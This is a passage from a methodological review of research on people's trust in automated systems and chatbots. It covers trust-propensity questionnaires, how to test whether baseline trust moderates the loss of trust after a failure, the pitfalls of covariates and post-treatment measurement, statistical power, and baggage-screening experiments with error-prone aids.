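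Read literally, the item describes amplification, because people who agree with it start with trust and withdraw it when something goes wrong. But Patent and Searle, summarising earlier research, write that people with a high propensity to trust filter out unfavourable information and so become more resilient to breaches of trust, which would be buffering. Someone who reacts in either way could honestly agree with the item.

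Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. A wary person disagrees because she doesn't trust machines in the first place. But someone who trusts machines whatever they do might also disagree, because no reason would make him stop trusting them. His answer would lower his propensity score, even though he trusts machines the most.

Most people probably don't read questionnaires this closely. The high correlations between the parts of PTT-A suggest that people who endorse a trusting stance mostly also believe that machines are competent and well-meaning. They may treat the item as another way of asking whether they trust machines. If so, the score is a reasonable measure of how much trust they start with, but not of how they respond to a failure. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this interpretation. Participants agreed with the item less when it was about a language-model planner that had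 just got one of two plans wrong than when it was about a program that was always right, even though the item, taken literally, could be equally true of both.

Few other items mention failures. Patent and Searle's working definition of interpersonal propensity included the condition "unless proven otherwise", but they found this idea in only a few of the 26 questionnaires. To learn how people respond to failures, researchers have to ask about failures, for example how many false references a person would accept before giving up on a chatbot.

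### The perfect automation schema

One questionnaire does include beliefs about failure. Huber, Lee, Merritt and colleagues developed it as the first measure of the perfect automation schema, in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). It has two scales, one for each half of the schema: "high expectations", the belief that automated systems are nearly perfect, and "all-or-none thinking", the belief that a system that makes a single error is flawed.

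In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that made mistakes and reported their trust. Scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after errors. Huber and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, who later revised the questionnaire, say that high expectations are closer to the propensity to trust machines.

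All-or-none thinking differs from trust propensity. A person with high propensity and low all-or-none thinking can trust machines readily and still expect them to make occasional errors, as most people do with a satnav. Someone with low propensity can be wary of machines because he thinks one error makes them worthless, which is high all-or-none thinking. Evidence that all-or-none thinkers lose more trust after a failure therefore doesn't show that people with high trust propensity do.

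The finding also explains less than it may seem to, because people who say that a system that errs is flawed have almost said that they will rate it lower when it errs. It is still informative, because the questionnaire was about automation in general and the loss of trust was in a particular aid. But it doesn't show why these people are so strict, or whether they are as strict with a chatbot as with a calculator.

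Gibson and colleagues report that the original questionnaire had poor internal consistency. Their revised version was more consistent, but it predicted how trustworthy people found a system and whether they intended to rely on it only about as well as the original. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported the broader idea that people expect perfection from automation, but more recent research has contradicted it.

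Whether people check a machine's work is also separate from their propensity to trust it. *Automation induced complacency potential* (2019) introduces a questionnaire with one scale about using automation to reduce workload and another about monitoring it. Both scales were distinct from propensity to trust. Only the monitoring scale was related to how complacent people said they would be in hypothetical situations, with a correlation of −0.42. A propensity score can't replace a measure of monitoring, which affects whether the chatbot user finds the false reference, or of all-or-none thinking, which affects how she interprets it.

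### Stable trait or current opinion

Trust propensity is supposed to be fairly stable. To check this, Scholz and colleagues gave people the PTT-A questionnaire twice, about a year apart, and judged the agreement between the two sets of scores acceptable. They compare it to the stability of agreeableness, a standard personality trait.

This is good evidence that PTT-A measures more than a passing mood, but it has two limits. First, a retest correlation shows whether people keep their rank, so it would be perfect even if every participant had lost exactly one point over the year and the whole group had become more wary. Second, participants answered in the summer of 2021 and again in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The result therefore covers a year in which most people's experience of automated technology changed little.

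People may also picture different things when they read "automated technological systems". Someone who thought of car assembly robots in 2021 might think of a chatbot today, and answer differently without having become more or less trusting. Patent and Searle raise a similar problem with items about experts. Public trust in experts has fallen, so a lower score could reflect that general decline as much as the person's own propensity to trust. Opinions of AI probably change faster than opinions of experts.

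Scholz and colleagues' theory allows propensity towards machines to change somewhat, because they see it as a product of general personality and a person's history with technology. A series of bad experiences with chatbots should therefore eventually lower the score, while a single false reference should barely move it. The distinction between trait and opinion is then one of degree and depends on how a statement is worded. People answer a statement about machines in general from decades of experience, one about chatbots from a few years, and one about Planner A from the last ten minutes.

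The timing of the questionnaire therefore matters in a study of failures. Scholz and colleagues measured propensity in one survey and trust in particular robots in a later one, which keeps opinions of the robots out of the propensity score. If participants answer after the failure, those who reacted badly to it may also rate machines in general lower, and would then look as if they had been wary all along.

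### How well the scores predict trust

In Scholz and colleagues' study, participants watched short videos of two robots introducing themselves. PTT-A scores predicted how trustworthy participants found the robots, and whether they would want to use them, better than the matching questionnaire about trust in people did. Depending on the outcome, PTT-A explained 1 to 17 percentage points more of the variation than that questionnaire alone.

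Behaviour was harder to predict. Participants imagined having £10 and choosing how much to send to a stranger or to an unfamiliar robot. The amount sent would triple, and the recipient could then send some back. Propensity to trust people and propensity to trust machines both predicted how much participants sent, but the machine measure was no better at predicting what they sent to the robot. Scholz and colleagues suspect that the imagined game was too unrealistic to reveal a difference.

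Questionnaires seem to measure trust propensity better when their wording is more specific. In a small experiment, 55 people answered a questionnaire about trusting "technology", a copy that replaced "technology" with "automated agent", and an older questionnaire about complacency. They then placed bets in a game with a small humanoid robot as their teammate. Only the "automated agent" version predicted both how trustworthy they found the robot and how they bet. It was also more consistent than the more general questionnaires.

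This may be because "technology" covers everything from kettles to missiles, so a narrower term removes noise. It may also be because a narrower term is closer to what participants are about to judge, so the score begins to include their opinion of it. This overlap is a minor concern with an unfamiliar robot. But a questionnaire about "AI chatbots" could predict trust in a famous chatbot very well because both measure nearly the same thing. Such a score would be little help in finding out how general trust affects the reaction to a failure.

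Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the idea that propensity matters at the start. Patent and Searle say the evidence consistently shows that people with a higher interpersonal propensity see others as more trustworthy, and they cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and LePine as part of it. But they question how it dealt with inconsistent questionnaires. Random error in a questionnaire weakens its correlations with other measures, so analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Where a study hadn't reported its reliability, Colquitt and colleagues filled in an average. Patent and Searle suspect that researchers are more likely to leave out low values. If a study finds a correlation of 0.20 with a questionnaire whose true reliability is 0.50, the corrected figure should be 0.28, but assuming a reliability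 of 0.78 gives only 0.23. The pooled estimate may therefore be too low.

The evidence on propensity is more limited for machines. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of trust in robots in which the robot's performance was the most important influence. Far fewer studies had looked at differences between people, so the pooled results are less informative about them. The paper also cites an experiment in which dispositional trust was related to trust in an automated system mainly early on, as Lee and See would expect. Studies that measure trust at different points can therefore produce different estimates of how much propensity matters, even if they use the same questionnaire.

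## How studies control for baseline trust

Researchers who study failures often measure trust propensity and control for it by adding it to their statistical model as a covariate. This keeps differences in propensity from blurring or distorting the estimate of how much trust people lose on average after a failure. It does not show whether trusting people lose more trust than wary ones, which requires a test of moderation.

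### What random assignment already achieves

A researcher can randomly assign participants to see a chatbot either invent a reference or give a real one, then ask everyone to rate their trust in it. Random assignment balances baseline trust, mood and other traits across the groups, so on average the groups differ only in what the chatbot did. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains that the difference between the groups' average ratings is then an unbiased estimate of the failure's effect. The researcher doesn't need to measure anything else that influences trust.

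Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over many repetitions, but the result of a single experiment can still be off by chance. With 24 people in each group, the groups' average propensity to trust will typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. If trust rises by 0.4 points per standard deviation of propensity, and the more trusting group happens to see the failure, the drop in trust will look about 0.12 points too small. Adding propensity as a covariate corrects this. Some researchers first test whether the groups differ significantly in propensity, which is unnecessary if assignment was random, because any difference is then due to chance.

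Adjusting for a covariate also makes the estimate more precise. Ratings vary within each group partly because some people are more trusting than others, and the model can remove that part of the variation. If a covariate correlates with trust at r within each group, 1 − r² of the variance remains unexplained. Adjusting for a propensity-to-trust score that correlates at 0.33 therefore improves precision as much as adding about 12% more participants. A rating of initial trust in the same chatbot might correlate at 0.7, which would be equivalent to nearly doubling the number of participants.

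### Why a covariate doesn't test moderation

To test moderation, the model needs a term that lets the size of the drop vary with propensity:

trust = b0 + b1F + b2P + b3FP.

F is 1 for people who saw the failure and 0 for everyone else. P is propensity in standard deviations above or below the average. The last term, called the interaction, multiplies the two. For a hypothetical study with a 7-point scale, let b0 = 5.0, b1 = −1.0, b2 = 0.4 and b3 = −0.3.

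| | Wary person (P = −1) | Average person (P = 0) | Trusting person (P = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Failure | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Drop | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Trust drops by 1.0 + 0.3P, so a higher propensity to trust amplifies the loss. The trusting person loses nearly twice as much trust as the wary person but still ends up with slightly more. The coefficient b2 gives the effect of propensity on trust when nothing goes wrong, and only b3 measures moderation.

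If the researcher leaves out b3 and enters propensity only as a covariate, the model estimates the same drop for everyone. With two groups of equal size, it estimates that trust falls from 5.25 to 4.25 for the trusting person and from 4.75 to 3.75 for the wary person. The drop of 1.0 is correct on average but wrong for both people. So when a paper reports that a failure reduced trust "after controlling for propensity", the data could contain amplification, buffering or neither.

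Leaving out the interaction can also make propensity look irrelevant. *To interact or not to interact* (2025) shows in simulations that a model that omits a real interaction can estimate a variable's effect as close to zero when it isn't. If b3 were −0.8, the trusting person would fall from 5.4 to 3.6 and the wary person only from 4.6 to 4.4. Higher propensity would raise trust by 0.4 in one group and lower it by 0.4 in the other, and a model without b3 would average these effects to zero.

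Some researchers analyze the two groups separately instead, but finding a significant effect of propensity in only one group doesn't show that the failure changed its role. Suppose the example has 64 people per group, and ratings scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 1.2. Propensity would then have a significant effect without a failure (0.4, with a standard error of 0.15) but not after one (0.1, with the same standard error). The difference between the two effects would be 0.3 with a standard error of 0.21, which isn't significant.

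Comparing correlations is no safer. Smithson and Shou (2016) show in *Moderator effects differ on alternative effect-size measures* that an effect can appear moderated on one common measure but not on another, or moderated in the opposite direction. Suppose each standard deviation of propensity to trust adds 0.4 points to trust in both groups, but the failure raises the standard deviation of trust ratings from 0.8 to 1.2. The correlation between propensity and trust then falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though trusting and wary people lost the same number of points on average.

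Even a well-estimated b3 doesn't prove that propensity causes the difference, because only exposure to the failure is randomly assigned. People with high propensity may also use chatbots more, for example, and know that false references are common. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, by Bansak (2021), uses the term "causal moderation" only for cases in which changing the moderator would change the treatment's effect. Adding experience alone to the model adjusts only for differences in how much trust people have. To rule out experience as the real reason, a researcher also has to add the product of experience and F, which lets the drop in trust vary with experience.

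### When to ask about propensity

When participants fill in the propensity questionnaire after the failure, its effect on their answers can produce buffering out of nothing.

Suppose half of all people are trusting, with average trust in the chatbot of 5.4, and half are wary, with an average of 4.6. In each half, the failure lowers trust by 2 points for half the people and doesn't change it for the rest. Both halves therefore lose 1 point on average, so general trust does not moderate the effect of the failure. Now suppose the trusting people who lost 2 points are so annoyed that they describe themselves as wary of machines in general.

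| Self-description after the task | Average trust, no failure | Average trust, failure | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Wary | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Trusting people now seem immune to the failure, because everyone who was not immune has moved to the other row.

Montgomery and colleagues caused a similar distortion deliberately. They had 1,234 people, mostly Democrats, read about Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. The researchers then controlled for how far each participant's politics were from the judge's, using estimates of her politics that participants gave after the endorsement. The effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Among people who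 felt politically close to the judge, the endorsement seemed to increase support by 0.26, and among the others it seemed to reduce support by 0.46. The endorsement had made her look more conservative, so different kinds of people felt close to her in the two groups, and random assignment no longer guaranteed a fair comparison.

This mistake is common. Of 75 experiments that leading political science journals published between 2012 and 2014, 35 controlled for something the treatment could have changed, or excluded people based on it. Testing whether the treatment changed it is not a reliable safeguard, because a non-significant difference doesn't prove there was no change. Some people's scores may also have risen while others' fell, leaving the average about the same.

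Excluding participants who overlooked the failure causes the same problem, even though it seems sensible because a false reference can't upset someone who believes it is real. The other group had no failure to overlook, so the researcher can't exclude the matching people there. If careful people are also harsher judges, the failure group will contain too many harsh judges. Comparing all participants in their randomly assigned groups avoids this, although it estimates the effect of producing a false reference rather than the effect of noticing one.

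Asking about propensity beforehand carries a different risk. Rating six statements about trusting machines may make a participant pay more attention to the chatbot's trustworthiness. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this dilemma in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*. Such priming affects the estimate of moderation if it makes the failure matter more to some people than to others, but not if it raises or lowers everyone's ratings equally. Blackwell and colleagues show that, without any assumption about how much priming occurs, even researchers who ask beforehand can't establish the direction of the moderation among unprimed people.

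That is a worst case, and the cited evidence is mostly reassuring. In one experiment, asking the questions before or after the treatment made little difference to the estimated interaction. In another project, results were similar whether the questions came just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. But other studies have found priming effects, some of which lasted for weeks. In research on failures, asking about trust after the failure is probably the more serious mistake, because an annoying failure can obviously lower people's opinion of machines.

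The best solution is to measure trust in a separate survey some time before the experiment. Researchers who have only one session can randomly assign people to answer the trust questions first or last. Horowitz and Klaus used random ordering in a Kenyan study that tested whether politicians' promises about land appealed more to people who felt their land was insecure. They asked 188 people the questions about land before the speech and 187 people after it. The estimated interaction was positive in both groups, but it was statistically significant only when Blackwell and colleagues combined them. A large difference between the groups would have suggested that the order of the questions affected the results.

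### Propensity or initial trust

Many studies control for initial trust in the system, either instead of propensity to trust or alongside it. Initial trust usually predicts later trust better than propensity does, so controlling for it improves precision more, but it can also change what the study measures.

Suppose that a person's drop in trust depends only on how much they trusted this chatbot beforehand. Someone who rated it 5.0 loses 1.0, and each additional point of initial trust adds 0.75 to the drop. Trusting people start at 5.4 on average and lose 1.3, while wary people start at 4.6 and lose 0.7, as in the regression example. But a trusting person and a wary person who both start at 5.0 each lose 1.0. Trusting people therefore lose more trust on average, but no more than other people with the same initial trust.

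These results differ because of how initial trust enters the model. If it is an ordinary covariate, b3 stays at −0.3 and the estimate becomes more precise. If the researcher also adds the product of initial trust and F, b3 goes to zero, because initial trust now accounts for the whole difference. The second model can help explain why trusting people lose more trust, but it doesn't show that they lose no more than others. On its own, the phrase "controlling for initial trust" could refer to either model.

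Comparing people with equal initial trust also means comparing somewhat unusual people. If a trusting person and a wary person both give a new chatbot a 5.0, the trusting person may have heard something bad about it, and the wary person may have had a good recommendation. They could react differently to a false reference because of what they heard.

Researchers have to measure initial trust before the failure and before anything else they vary. In the experiment by Kraus et al., for example, some participants received a briefing about malfunctions, so a trust rating taken after the briefing would already include part of its effect.

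### Change scores and starting scores

A researcher with ratings from before and after the failure can either subtract the earlier rating from the later one and use this change score as the outcome, or use the later rating as the outcome and the earlier one as a covariate. With random assignment, both methods give an unbiased estimate of the average drop, but they aren't equally precise. The table gives the variance that remains within each group, as a multiple of the variance of the later rating alone, assuming the ratings have the same variance both times.

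| Correlation between the two ratings | Change score | Earlier rating as covariate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

If the correlation between the earlier and later ratings is below 0.5, a change score is noisier than the later rating alone. Using the earlier rating as a covariate is never noisier than either, because the model estimates how much weight to give it.

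The choice matters more in studies that show everyone the failure and have no comparison group. Such studies often group people by their first rating and compare how far each group's ratings fell. Extreme ratings tend to be partly accidental, so the next rating tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has happened, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose the average rating is 5.0 and a fifth of the variance in first ratings is random error. People who first gave a 6.5 would give 6.2 on average if asked again, and people who gave a 3.5 would give 3.8. If a failure lowers everyone's rating by exactly 1 point, the high group goes from 6.5 to 5.2 and the low group from 3.5 to 2.8. Their drops are 1.3 and 0.7, the same as in the regression example, although here there is no amplification.

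Sorting people by propensity largely avoids this, because random errors in a questionnaire about machines have little to do with random errors in the first rating of the chatbot. Change scores then work well, but using the first rating as a covariate introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose again that everyone loses exactly 1 point, that trusting and wary people start at 5.4 and 4.6 on average, and that random error makes up a quarter of the variance in first ratings among people with the same propensity. A trusting person who gives a 5.0 has probably rated the chatbot lower than she usually would, and a wary person who gives a 5.0 has probably rated it higher. Their next ratings tend to move back toward their usual levels, so the trusting person seems to lose 0.2 points less than the wary one, which looks like buffering.

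The same random error can look like amplification or buffering, depending on the analysis. A comparison group that sees no failure solves both problems, because its ratings drift in the same way and comparing the groups cancels the drift. Studies without such a group are weak evidence about moderation unless they measured propensity to trust separately and analysed simple changes in ratings. Even then, trusting and wary people's ratings may have been moving in different directions before the failure.

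A comparison group doesn't correct for the limits of the scale. On a 1-to-7 scale, a failure bad enough to lower everyone's trust by 3 points takes a person from 6 to 3, but someone who starts at 3 can fall only to 1. The wary person's loss looks smaller than it is, which exaggerates amplification. The top of the scale causes the opposite error. A very trusting person might have answered 8 if she could, so a loss of 2 points shows up as a drop from 7 to 6. Researchers can reduce both errors by using a scale with more room at the ends and by choosing a failure that doesn't push many people to the bottom.

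### Measurement error

Random error in the propensity questionnaire doesn't bias the estimated average drop in a randomised experiment, though it means the covariate improves precision less. It does bias the estimate of moderation towards zero. If b3 is really −0.3 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.68, the expected estimate is about −0.25, because some of the people who score as trusting aren't. That reliability is realistic, because Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, who modelled the trust drop directly in *Do you still trust me?* (2020), had a propensity scale with an alpha of 0.68. In *Nothing wrong about change* (2020), a simulation study about predicting who benefits from cognitive training, a larger sample mainly made estimates more precise, while a more reliable measure also moved them away from zero.

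Measurement error in a covariate can make another variable seem to have an independent effect when it has none. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both go up in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, does not reliably remove it. Ice cream sales still predicted deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulated datasets of 120 observations each, because the ratings captured only part of the effect of temperature.

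Initial trust ratings can be an imperfect control, as the heat ratings were. In the example where initial trust accounted for all of the moderation, b3 went to zero once the model included the product of initial trust and F, but that assumed initial trust was measured perfectly. If random error makes up a quarter of the variance in initial ratings among people with the same propensity, b3 shrinks only to −0.075, and the researcher may conclude that propensity has an effect of its own.

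A bigger sample makes researchers more likely to find an independent effect that doesn't exist, because even small spurious effects become significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 participants, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, this would happen 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With a reliability of 0.4, it would happen 48% of the time. Structural equation models, which estimate measurement error explicitly, can keep the rate at 5% if their assumptions hold.

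### How many participants a test of moderation needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. In the regression example, suppose half the participants see the failure and ratings scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation σ of 1.2 points. For a coefficient b, a power of 80% at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

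N = 31.4σ²/b².

Detecting the average drop of 1.0 requires about 45 participants. Detecting the interaction of 0.3 requires about 500, because an effect 0.3 times as large requires 1/0.3², or about 11, times as many people. If the propensity questionnaire has a reliability of 0.68, the number rises to about 740. Adding initial trust as an ordinary covariate reduces the 500 to about 260 if it correlates at 0.7 with later trust.

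In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers on people who make decisions with the help of AI and found a median of 48 participants per study. A study of that size is large enough to detect the average drop in the example, but it has only about a 14% chance of detecting the interaction.

More general sample-size figures depend on what researchers assume about the size and shape of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (2023) sorts interactions into types. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) summarises its results for a power of 80%.

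| Type of interaction | Example | Assumed size, compared with a typical main effect | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed effect | The failure lowers trusting people's trust and raises wary people's | Equal | 256 |
| Effect disappears in one group | Only trusting people lose trust | Half | 1,024 |
| Effect is weaker in one group | Both lose trust, trusting people more | A quarter to a fifth | 5,575 |

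Buffering and amplification will usually belong in the last row, since inventing a source almost never increases people's trust in a chatbot. The 500 in the regression example is much lower than 5,575 because the example assumes a large average drop and a large difference between trusting and wary people. Schweizer and Köppel caution that the assumed sizes may be too small. They also describe a rule that doesn't depend on typical sizes. If a failure affects only one of two equally large groups, detecting the interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting that group's drop in a separate study. For the same total number of participants, each drop is estimated from half of them, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one drop from the other doubles the variance again.

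Small studies miss real interactions and also add false ones to the literature. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of large replication projects in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They think low power is an important reason, though researchers may also have searched through subgroups until one gave a result. A small study that reports striking buffering or amplification therefore deserves some scepticism.

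*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a page from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, mentions research on how selecting participants from part of a variable's range reduces statistical power. If a study attracts mainly AI enthusiasts and their propensity scores are only half as spread out as the general public's, it needs four times as many people for the same power. Dividing participants into "trusting" and "wary" at the median also wastes information, about as much as discarding a third of the participants if scores are normally distributed. A tutorial, *Power Analyses for Interaction Effects in Cross-Sectional Regressions*, comes with free software that takes reliability and the correlation between variables into account.

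A non-significant interaction in a small study is weak evidence that trusting and wary people react alike. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* (2011), written for medical trials, advises researchers to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and to check whether the study could have found it. With 48 participants and an estimated b3 of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval in the example would run from about −0.7 to 0.7. That range would include amplification more than twice as strong as in the example, and equally strong buffering.

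### What researchers do in practice

The review by Vereschak and colleagues suggests that few studies of trust in AI could have tested whether people's general propensity to trust affects how much their trust drops after a failure. Only three of the 83 papers it covered considered individual differences such as age, gender or culture. The reviewers call for more research on these differences and recommend asking participants about their earlier experience with AI, because someone with bad experiences may overreact to a new error.

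The timing of questionnaires varied across the 55 studies that used them. The table leaves out studies that gave questionnaires after each block of tasks or each experimental condition, and some studies may have used more than one schedule.

| When participants rated their trust | Studies | What the ratings can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 3 | Initial trust |
| After use | 22 | Differences between groups, but not how far any one person's trust fell |
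| Before and after use | 5 | Each person's overall change |
| After every decision | 13 | Changes around a single error |

A study that has participants rate their trust only once, after the task, can still estimate b3 if it uses random assignment, includes a group that sees no failure, and measures propensity to trust before the task. We can't tell from Vereschak and colleagues' figures how many of the 22 studies met these conditions.

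Measurement quality was uneven too. Only 14 of 34 papers reported statistics on how well their trust questionnaire had worked, and 24 studies used a single question. The reviewers regard single questions as less suitable for something as complex as trust, but such questions are quick enough to ask after every decision. Researchers therefore often have to choose between one good measurement at the end of a study and many rough ones during it.

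Scharowski and colleagues cite a more recent review, which estimated that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires and that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust. Most studies would therefore miss a rise in distrust.

Researchers who measure propensity to trust don't always use it to explain reactions to errors. For example, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) measured it in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, but their main statistical model included only the setting and the errors' severity and timing. This is reasonable for a study about errors, since random assignment already keeps differences in propensity from biasing the main results, but it leaves open whether more trusting people reacted differently.

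### A design that would test moderation

A suitable experiment could begin with an online survey of machine trust propensity and experience with chatbots. The researchers would recruit people with a wide range of scores, including some who avoid AI. A few weeks later, the same people would ask an unfamiliar chatbot for ten references, and after each one the program would show them whether it was real. For half of them, chosen at random, the eighth reference would be false. Everyone would rate their trust on a finely graded 7-point scale before the first request, just before the eighth and just after it.

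The main analysis would predict the rating after the eighth reference from F, P and their product, with the rating just before that reference as an ordinary covariate. The researchers would keep everyone in the analysis, including people who paid no attention to the false reference. They would publish this plan in advance and report the estimated drop at high and low propensity, with confidence intervals, whether or not b3 was significant.

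A study would need about 400 participants to detect a b3 of 0.3 with 90% power, assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a correlation of 0.7 between the two ratings and a propensity questionnaire with a reliability of 0.85. It would need about 1,600 to detect a difference half as large.

A second analysis could add the product of F and the earlier rating, preferably in a model that allows for measurement error. If b3 then shrank towards zero, trusting people would be losing more trust mainly because they started with more trust in this chatbot. After the final rating, participants could also explain the error in their own words.

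## Experiments with automated aids that err repeatedly

Many experiments on trust in automation have people make dozens or hundreds of decisions with an aid that errs at a set rate. A participant might search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of a detector that assesses each one. They rate their trust in the detector before and after the task. Because the final rating mostly reflects what the participant has learned about the error rate, the change in trust can look like amplification even if trusting and wary people react to each error in the same way.

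Suppose a trusting screener expects the detector to be right 90% of the time and a wary one expects 50%, and both hold these beliefs as firmly as if they had already checked ten of its answers. The table gives their expectations before and after 200 images, if both learn exactly as the formula from the worked example requires.

| Detector's accuracy | Trusting person | Wary person |
|---|---|---|
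| 90% | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.90 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

With the 70% detector, the trusting person's expectation falls by 0.19 and the wary person's rises by 0.19. Both give every error the same weight and end up close to the detector's true accuracy. The trusting person's expectation falls because it started above that accuracy, not because only the trusting person held the errors against the detector.

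Comparing people who used different detectors is a fairer test. Replacing the 90% detector with the 70% one lowers both people's final expectations by 0.19, however far apart they were at the start. The formula therefore predicts no moderation in this comparison. If researchers find that detector quality matters more to trusting people, high expectations alone can't be the reason.

### Baggage screening

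Merritt and Ilgen (2008) made this comparison in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*. They had 255 students look for weapons in X-ray images and decide whether to clear each bag or pull it aside. An automated detector, which came in a better and a worse version, helped them.

Students with a higher propensity to trust machines trusted the detector more at first, but their propensity was not related to their trust after the task. The link between propensity and initial trust is a common finding. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, also found that propensity strongly predicted initial trust in an automated aid. The emotions induced in that study were not significantly related to trust or reliance.

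Ordinary learning could explain why propensity stopped mattering, since the two people in the table end up within 0.02 of each other. But the students with high propensity reportedly trusted the poor detector less than other students did. Learning the error rate can't produce this reversal, because the trusting person in the table never ends up below the wary one. If the trusting students started with more trust than the others and finished with less, they lost more of it, which is the pattern labelled strong amplification in the first table of this reference.

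The reversal also suggests a different reason why propensity was unrelated to trust after the task. Propensity may have raised trust in the good detector and lowered trust in the poor one, so that the two effects cancelled out on average.

A complete reversal is the easiest kind of interaction to detect, and a sample of 255 people is about large enough to detect a reversal of typical size. With the same sample, there would be only about a 50% chance of detecting the milder amplification in the earlier regression example. The reversal is therefore a striking result from a moderately large experiment, but it needs replication, particularly because Gibson and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with a single failure.

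Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso used a similar task in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014). Their 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers measured how trustworthy each person expected automation to be, which is close to machine trust propensity, and also asked how much they trusted the aid and how reliable it seemed. People who expected automation to be highly trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it got worse or better.

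Surprise alone would not produce this pattern. In the formula, someone who expects 90% accuracy loses more belief after an error than someone who expects 50%, but gains less after a success (0.009 compared with 0.045, if both have an n of 10). Betrayal does not explain the pattern either, because it gives people no reason to gain extra trust when the aid improves. The result fits Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people are better judges of what to trust. It would also fit if trusting people held their beliefs less firmly, since a smaller n makes beliefs change more after both errors and successes.

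### Changing what people blame

In *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, a thesis that used the same task with 176 participants, Pop (2013) concluded that people with high expectancy were more sensitive because they attributed the aid's errors to the situation rather than to the automation. In the later article, Pop and colleagues manipulated this attribution directly, and the difference between people with high and low expectancy disappeared.

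This seems to conflict with the idea that blaming the task protects trust in the system. Blaming the task probably does protect trust after a single failure. Someone who thinks that a scanner missed a knife because the bag was unusually cluttered has little reason to doubt it on the next bag. Over 200 images, though, the same explanation can lead her to notice that the scanner does badly with cluttered bags, so she trusts it less when many of them come through and more when the bags are tidy. Someone who decides after the first few errors that the scanner is just bad has no reason to look for such patterns, and may not notice when it improves. Pop and colleagues similarly argue that attributing errors to external factors helps people understand when automation is more or less reliable.

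Manipulating people's attributions gives stronger evidence about cause than a questionnaire alone could. If researchers had only found that more trusting people blamed the situation more often, both tendencies might have come from something else, such as experience with machines. But the difference disappeared when the researchers changed the attributions directly, so attribution probably affects how closely people's trust follows the aid's reliability.

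It's less certain that high expectancy causes people to blame the situation, since the researchers could not assign expectancy at random. The difference could also disappear either because wary people become as sensitive as trusting people or because trusting people become as insensitive as wary ones. The recommendation to attribute errors to external factors suggests the first, as it would be odd advice if it made anyone's trust less accurate.

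An explanation of why an aid errs can also help users predict when it will err. A screener who is told that the aid often errs on cluttered bags knows where to look for errors, whatever she blames for them. That information alone could improve sensitivity. Researchers could separate its effect from that of blame by giving one group a cause that helps them predict errors and another group a cause that doesn't, such as random electrical interference.

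A sample of 225 is also small for testing whether changing the attribution removed the difference. That test requires showing that the interaction between expectancy and reliability changed, and estimating such a change takes about four times as many people as estimating an interaction of the same size in the whole sample. The thesis and the article also share a task and an author, and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

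Expecting perfection doesn't seem to explain why the trusting participants reacted more strongly either. In Huber and colleagues' studies of the perfect automation schema, all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after errors, but high expectations were not.

All-or-none thinking is unlikely to explain much of the difference between trusting and wary people in general, because the two halves of the schema were only weakly correlated. The trusting students in Merritt and Ilgen's experiment might still have disliked the poor detector because they were also all-or-none thinkers.

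### Trust after every decision

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle came closer to isolating single errors because they asked participants for a trust rating after every decision. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. Then they saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to choose the one in each pair that they had seen before.

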